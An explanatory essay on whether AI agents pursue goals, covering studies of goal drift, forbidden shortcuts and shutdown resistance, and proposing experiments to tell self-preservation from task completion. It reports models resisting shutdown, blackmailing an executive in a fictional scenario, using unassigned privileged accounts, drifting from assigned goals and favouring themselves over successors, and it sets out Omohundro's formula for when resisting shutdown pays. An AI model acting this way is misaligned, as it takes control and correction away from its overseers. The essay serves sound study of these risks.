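The network still contained something like a goal. Eleven of the 128 channels in one layer, each a grid of activations, tracked the location of the cheese. When the researchers raised a single activation in one of these channels, the network often went to the matching place in the maze instead of to the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the corner. The network therefore seems to use an internal representation of where the cheese is, but the maze's layout affects whether that representation determines where it goes.

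### Influences that depend on the situation

The forum report drew on shard theory, a proposal about how rewards shape what an agent values. According to the overview *Shard Theory*, a reward strengthens whatever computations were active shortly before it. A baby who grabs a red lollipop and tastes sugar becomes more likely to reach for red disks. A "shard" is a computation strengthened this way that steers behavior in situations that activate it. A trained agent would have many shards, and they could conflict, as in a person who alternates between binge drinking and carefully avoiding bars.

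Shard theory had one success with the maze network. Before the project began, Alex Turner, one of the researchers, proposed checking whether straight-line distance mattered after accounting for the number of steps, and it seemed to. But someone who can add a shard for each new behavior has the same problem as the ethologists who could add a drive for each one. To make a prediction, they have to say in which situations a shard will control behavior, and that requires the axes of a state space. *Shard Theory* also keeps the idea of a utility function, treating shards as the form it takes in an agent too limited to represent a complete one.

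### Drifting away from a goal

The maze network's state held only one picture, but an agent on a long task builds up a history. Researchers call its tendency to depart from its assigned goal over time "goal drift". Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a simulated investment fund, with instructions either to maximize profits or to minimize carbon emissions. Emails and news articles then pressured them to pursue the other goal. The drift score was roughly how much this pressure reduced the share of the budget that an agent invested according to its assigned goal. With profits as the goal, scores ranged from .51 to .93 when the instructions simply stated the goal. They were much lower when the instructions called it the agent's "one and only goal", which is good evidence that a state-space description should include instruction strength.

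In another test, the agents had to pursue profits before switching to cutting emissions. They drifted more after a longer profit phase, perhaps because the instructions were farther back in the text, or because the text contained more examples of the agent buying profitable stocks. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single token repeated to the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they instead replaced the agent's own messages with random text, drift grew with the number of such messages. They took this as a sign that the agents copy patterns in their own record, though most of the correlations behind this were not statistically significant. In the invented example, the missing axis might therefore be how often the agent has already skipped the tests, rather than how long ago it read the rule.

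Newer models hardly drifted under the same pressure. But when Menon, Saebo and colleagues gave them the record of an older model that had already drifted, several continued in the same direction (*Inherited Goal Drift*, 2026). Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Being able to resist pressure from other people's messages evidently did not protect the other models from a bad record that appeared to be their own.

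In a separate experiment, Menon and colleagues tested which goal the models would follow if the system prompt gave one and the user immediately asked for the opposite. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, but Claude resisted drift more in several of the drift experiments. This reversal counts against a single drive, because one level of adherence to the system prompt for each model could not explain both results.

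Factors can also combine in ways that an additive map would miss. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents a rule and 12 tasks in random order. One rule required them to pass on users' data without anonymizing it. GPT-5 mini always obeyed this rule in ordinary code but broke it almost every time when comments in the code argued for privacy. Someone who mapped only the number of completed tasks would have predicted full compliance. With another rule, which favored speed over security, GPT-5 mini's violations under pressure rose to 100 percent by the ninth task.

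Saebo and colleagues infer that the agents hold some values, such as security and privacy, more strongly than others, because similar pressure in the opposite direction usually had much less effect. That may be right, but some of the comments were presented as orders from security staff or a legal department. An agent could have taken these for newer instructions from the same company. If so, the relevant axis would be how official a comment looks.

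Drift need not continue forever. *Drift No More?* (2025) treats drift in conversations as a random process with stable resting points, like the valleys in the model of eating and drinking. In this model, a conversation settles at some distance from where it started, and an intervention can change where it settles. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines drift in terms of goals, as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal. Its example is an agent that checks other agents' answers and rejects ones that were good enough for the task. The two descriptions are compatible, but only a map of the agent's state would show when the subgoal takes over.

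### Replaying an agent

A researcher can start a hundred runs of a language-model agent from the same saved text, then change one sentence and start a hundred more. Testing the agent doesn't use up its state the way testing a dove did, which was a serious problem because nobody can return a dove to the moment before it ate. A researcher can also give one agent's whole history to another, as Menon and colleagues did. Their models behaved differently given the same history, so each model needs its own map, and a developer who retrains a model may have to redraw it.

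An agent also lacks the variables that made doves convenient to study. Jimenez-Rodriguez and colleagues' simulated robot gets hungry because its designers wrote an equation that lowers its energy over time. A language-model agent has no such equation. If someone pauses it for a week and resumes it with the same text, it is in the same state, whereas a dove left without food for a week would be starving. Finishing a hundred tasks won't satisfy the agent either, except through any effect the record of those tasks has. Designers could build in something like a deficit, for example by showing the agent a budget that shrinks with every action.

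The greatest difficulty is choosing the axes, because so many features of a text could matter. Food and water were obvious axes for a dove because biologists knew it needs both. A researcher studying an AI agent might never think to test whether it acts differently when a comment in the code looks official.

### What a goal predicts that a map does not

A goal such as "it wants to finish" is much shorter than a state-space map, and it covers obstacles that nobody has listed. A map covers only tested conditions and those between or near them. It also covers only recorded actions, so it can't predict that an agent will find a new way to reach the same goal.

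*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested a prediction of this sort. If an agent wants to finish a task, it should take a forbidden shortcut more often when the official procedure cannot work. The study gave ten models office-like computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the agent had to submit a computing job before a deadline and could do so through a higher-privilege account it had not been assigned. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate of shortcuts by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the agents that success was critical had no comparable effect. This is also consistent with wanting to finish, because the official procedure still worked in those runs and the agents didn't need the shortcut.

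The goal predicted the direction of the change but not its size. Agents still avoided the shortcut in most runs where it was the only way to finish, and two Gemini models took about two-thirds of all the shortcuts in the study. The description "it wants to finish" would have predicted the behavior of most of the other models poorly unless it included what they would not do to finish.

A habit of trying something else after an error could also explain the increase, since a blocked procedure produces errors. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues included a condition in which the shortcut was useless, but the official procedure still worked. A condition with the procedure blocked and the shortcut useless would help separate the two explanations. An agent that wanted to finish, and could see that the shortcut would not help, should not use it, while one with the habit might try it anyway.

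A goal can also suggest an axis that applies to actions nobody has tested. Suppose the coding agent in the invented example gets a new tool that marks the tests as passed without running them. The table has no entry for this tool. But if the agent skips tests to save steps, its use of the tool should depend on how many steps the tool saves. When the rule is stated twice and the tests take 15 steps, the agent skips them in half of its runs, so a researcher might expect it to use the tool about that often. If it still skips the tests but almost never uses the tool, then faking a result must differ from skipping a test in some way other than the number of steps saved, and the map needs an axis for that difference.

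## Do AI agents that resist shutdown have a drive for self-preservation?

In some experiments, AI agents have kept working after receiving a message that they were about to shut down. An observer could say that these agents want to survive, or only that they want to finish their task. The two goals often predict the same behavior, because an agent can't finish its task once it has stopped running.

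### Omohundro's "basic drives"

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the best-known reason to expect self-preservation in AI. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives, including one toward self-protection. By "drives" he meant tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

His usual example is a robot that cares only about winning chess games. It can't win any without power, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. If the robot weighs up outcomes, it should resist when

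p × (V_on − V_off) > c

Resisting shutdown helps an agent achieve its goal when p(V_on − V_off) > c. Here V_on is how much of its goal the agent expects to achieve if it keeps running, V_off is how much it expects to achieve if it stops, p is how much resisting raises its chance of staying on, and c is how much of the goal it gives up by resisting. Suppose a robot that aims to win games expects to win ten more if it stays on and none if it is shut down. If resisting raises its chance of staying on by 50 percentage points but means losing one game, the robot gains five games on average and gives up one, for a net gain of four.

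A drive like hunger would add something to this. Let s be the value the agent puts on running for its own sake:

p × (V_on − V_off + s) > c

Omohundro's argument doesn't require s. Once the last tournament is over, V_on equals V_off, so the chess robot has no reason to resist shutdown, but an agent with a large s would still resist. A chess robot and a delivery robot could both protect themselves without sharing any inner quantity, just as a gull can remove eggshells and chase crows without one drive to protect its brood producing both behaviors.

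The argument has exceptions. Omohundro mentions odd goals, such as the goal of turning oneself off. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) raises a more important exception, that an agent may have several goals, some of which may favor shutdown. If the agent gives enough weight to what its operators want, V_off can be higher than V_on even when the task is half done. Developers train language models to follow instructions, so we can't predict from the argument alone what these models will do.

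### Math problems and a shutdown warning

In 2025 Palisade Research, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, reported that OpenAI's o3 sometimes interfered with its own shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues followed with a fuller study, which Thorstad describes. Thirteen models solved a series of math problems, requesting each new problem when ready. Partway through, each model received a message that its next request would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

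Resistance to shutdown depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. Telling the models to allow a shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of runs when also told to allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its task, but in only 2 percent when told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

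Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind ran a similar experiment, at first on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used a stricter standard, counting anything but immediate compliance as resistance. With the original instructions, the model complied in 7 percent of runs. When they told it in advance to allow a shutdown, it complied in 84 percent. When they also explained that shutdown took priority, and how to comply, it complied in all 1,000 runs. It still complied every time when they added that a newer model would replace it and that the shutdown would wipe it. The same instructions worked on o3 and o4-mini.

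In their most useful test, the shutdown came after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models complied every time. With the task finished, V_on and V_off should be about equal, so any resistance would have pointed to something like s. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that unclear instructions explained the behavior better than a survival drive did. They allowed that the models might have a mild preference for staying on, hidden by a stronger tendency to follow instructions.

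Palisade's researchers agreed with much of this. They said they had never attributed the resistance to a general survival motive, and that it came largely from something like a drive to complete tasks. They added that instructing models to prioritize shutdown had not eliminated resistance in every model they tested. Someone who tries enough wordings can probably remove almost any behavior, so finding one that works doesn't explain much about how models behave under the others.

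The remaining disagreement was about how much task-driven resistance matters. Some commenters argued that it is exactly what Omohundro predicted, since an agent could work out for each new task that it needs to stay on. Nanda answered that if an agent gets its goal from its instructions, the instructions can also limit how it pursues that goal. This is reassuring only if the agent respects those limits, and Grok 4 often didn't, even when its instructions addressed the conflict directly.

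### Shutdown tests and signing chimpanzees

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Her trainers were impressed, but they had not worked out how often apt combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that Nim's trainers had unknowingly prompted many of them.

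Summerfield and colleagues think that many studies of AI scheming make similar mistakes. They rely on striking examples, lack control conditions and don't say clearly what would count as evidence. In the shutdown tests, the model has conflicting instructions to solve all the problems and to let itself be shut down. If someone told a model to recommend one dessert but also told it that another was better, it might recommend either one, and people wouldn't consider that dangerous.

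A simple control would be to interrupt the math problems with an equally inconvenient instruction unrelated to shutdown, such as one to skip the remaining geometry questions. If models ignored that instruction as often as they resist shutdown, their resistance would not be specific to shutdown. But conflicting instructions can't fully explain Grok 4's behavior, because it continued to resist shutdown after the researchers had told it which instruction to follow.

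Some tests may also prompt a model to play a role. In an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025, models read fictional emails revealing that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair, and many of them resorted to blackmail. Summerfield and colleagues compare models to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly but is unlikely to hurt anyone after the show. They also note that the scenario left the model no other way to reach its goal. For similar reasons, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence for self-preservation from this experiment and one other as only weakly positive.

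One version of the blackmail experiment is harder to explain as an attempt to finish a task, because the replacement had the same goals as the model. Most models still blackmailed the executive. Some wrote that they didn't trust the description of the replacement, and others that self-preservation was critical. The models may have written either statement just because it fit the story, but an agent that cared only about its work would have had little reason to object to a replacement it trusted.

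Summerfield and colleagues also argue that a single example is not enough, even when the worst case is a catastrophe. In their comparison, a tennis player wrongly calls a serve out, and you need to see whether it keeps happening before you know if the player is a cheat. They also reject accepting weaker evidence because of the danger, since how bad something would be has no bearing on whether it is true. I think an operator whose agent won't stop has a problem whatever the reason, but needs to know the reason to fix it. Clearer instructions should help if the agent misread the original ones, but may do little if it values staying on.

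### Results from 2026

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven models responded to requests to stop, which were inserted into recorded sessions of agents doing programming work. The models could check whether each request came from their real operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8 percent of the time on one set of benchmark tasks, 3.6 percent on another and 1.4 percent on sessions recorded from real developers. The highest rate for any one model was Qwen 3.8 27B's 11.7 percent on the second benchmark, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3 percent.

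In all three settings, the models resisted least when the message said that the requesting team had cancelled the task. The cancellation resembles Adams and Dickinson's devaluation of their rats' food, and the result suggests that the resistance depended on the task still being worth doing. But the message didn't mention terminating the agent, so an agent with a survival drive would also have had less reason to resist.

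The developers' sessions offer a better comparison. In these, models resisted an order to terminate immediately, given in the name of a human overseer, 0.4 percent of the time. They resisted a polite request to stop and not continue with the task most often, 2.7 percent of the time, although it didn't mention terminating anything. If they had a survival drive, we would expect them to resist the termination order more often. But almost all the resistance to the polite request came from Qwen, so this is mainly evidence about one model.

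On the second benchmark, the most common reason models gave for resisting was that the request looked suspicious. Fable 5's resistance rate was 23 percent in an earlier version of the experiment, where it had no way to check requests, and 0 percent when it could check. The researchers also planted false shutdown requests in files the agents read. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 false requests, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none. Some apparent resistance to shutdown is therefore resistance to possible forgeries, which a developer would want. But some models verified a request and still carried on.

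Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, studied replacement instead of interruption. They asked 23 models whether a company should replace one AI system with another that scored slightly better on average. Each model judged the same case twice, once as the current system and once as its possible successor. In 3.5 percent of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored keeping the current system when in the first role and replacing it when in the second. GPT-5.2 did so in 61.3 percent.

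That is good evidence that the assigned role affects the answer, but the model may argue for whichever side it represents, as a lawyer does. A researcher could check this by asking it to act as a sales agent for one of the systems. If it defended that system just as strongly, its own survival would have little to do with its answers. A low rate is also ambiguous, because the model may defer to any challenger. In a test with real models' published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often agreed to let weaker models replace it.

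Even when a model does resist shutdown, self-preservation may not be the cause. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all the models it tested also acted to protect other models. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested that a general aversion to harming other agents might be responsible. A replication found that models protected a human employee from being fired about as much as they protected an AI agent from shutdown. The hunger and thirst scores of Anderson's rats both reflected how much the rats ran. Researchers likewise need to measure something besides self-preservation before naming what the shutdown tests measure.

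### A test that could decide

Real incidents can be as hard to interpret as experiments. *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, describes an internal OpenAI model that worked as a research assistant and read in a chat that an update would shut down its instance. The model considered arranging its own restart, dropped the idea, left handover notes and warned a researcher about the interruption. It may have been trying to protect itself or its work.

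To separate these explanations, a researcher could give an agent 20 problems to solve and vary what shutdown would cost it. Four measures would be especially useful:

| Measure | Self-preservation | Task completion | Misread instructions | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown after the task is finished | Resists | Complies | Complies | Resists if the story calls for it |
| Chance to stay on by giving up solved problems | Gives some up | Gives none up | Gives none up once the rules are clear | Gives up more in a dramatic story |
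| Choice between continuing and letting a better successor finish | Continues | Chooses the successor | Follows the instructions once they are clear | Continues if the story makes the successor a rival |
| Worse system takes over the task, but the agent keeps running | Accepts | Resists | Accepts once the instructions are clear | Resists if the story makes it a betrayal |

The last measure is useful because it reverses the usual predictions. An agent that wants to survive loses nothing when another system takes over its work, but an agent that wants the problems solved loses something.

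The researcher would run every test with and without a clear statement of which instruction takes priority, and with both a dramatic story and a dull one. The dull version might call the shutdown "closing the session" and leave out the executives and their emails. If resistance disappears when the priority is clear, the agent had probably misunderstood the instructions. If it disappears when the story is dull, role-play is the more likely explanation.

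Suppose two agents give these results with clear instructions and a dull story. The numbers are invented, and each percentage comes from 200 runs.

| Result | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Resists shutdown halfway through the task | 45% | 30% |
| Resists shutdown after finishing | 2% | 28% |
| Gives up 5 of its 20 solved problems to stay on | 1% | 22% |
| Continues instead of letting a better successor finish | 12% | 71% |
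| Resists when a worse system takes over but it keeps running | 41% | 4% |

In the usual test, shown in the top row, A looks more attached to its own survival than B. The other rows suggest that A mostly wants the problems solved and that B wants to keep running. The agents' ranking also reverses between the first and second rows, so a single level of self-preservation in each agent couldn't explain both results.

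An agent that cares only about the task should hand it to a better successor, so A's 12 percent needs an explanation. A may not believe that the successor is better. Omohundro (2013) argued in *Rational agents have universal drives* that even systems with copies of themselves would usually want to survive, because they would be surer of their own commitment to their goals than of anyone else's. The researcher could let A inspect the successor's work on similar problems. If the figure then dropped to 2 percent, distrust would be a good explanation.

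B's results are also less conclusive than they look. B might want to stay on to pursue some other goal that it acquired in training and nobody knows about. To test this, the researcher could offer to replace B with an exact copy with the same information. An agent protecting a hidden goal should accept if it trusts the offer, because the copy would pursue the goal just as well. But B might also accept because it regards the copy as itself. It is unclear what "self" means for a language model, since ending one session leaves the weights intact and other sessions running. In the study by Migliarini and colleagues, Qwen3-30B was less inclined to defend the current system when the successor was described as a fine-tuned version of it.

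### Ability, noise and recognition

An agent that never resists shutdown may be unable to. The researcher should first tell the agent, in a sealed simulation, to stay on if it can. If it fails, its compliance in the other tests is not evidence of what it prefers. The agent must also understand the choices, so the researcher should ask it afterward what would have happened under each one.

Chance is easier to rule out. In the invented results, A resisted shutdown halfway through the task in 90 runs, and B did so in 60. If the agents were equally likely to resist, a difference this large would occur only about once in 500 experiments. The researcher also needs to know how often each agent ignores harmless interruptions. If B ignores 28 percent of all messages that arrive after it finishes, its failure to shut down then is not evidence that it resists shutdown in particular.

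The hardest problem is that an agent may comply because it knows it is in a shutdown test. When Migliarini and colleagues told the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B that it was in an evaluation, its rate of self-preserving answers fell from about 33 to 20 percent. Testing agents in real sessions helps. Biyani and colleagues had two other language models estimate the probability that each transcript came from a test. The two sets of benchmark sessions averaged .92 and .97 even before the shutdown request. The developers' sessions averaged .43 before the request and .79 with it, close to the .81 that the same judges gave transcripts of ordinary use. But the agents may notice things the judges missed.

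Finally, the researcher should try the measures on a model that is known to value its own continuation. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training models to argue against their own shutdown. Their arguments cite unfinished work as well as the loss of accumulated context, so a model that had learned them might score like an agent that wants to finish its task. The study also includes a comparison version that recommends keeping the system running but leaves out any personal stake. If the four measures don't distinguish between these two versions, they are unlikely to identify a survival drive that nobody deliberately trained into a model.
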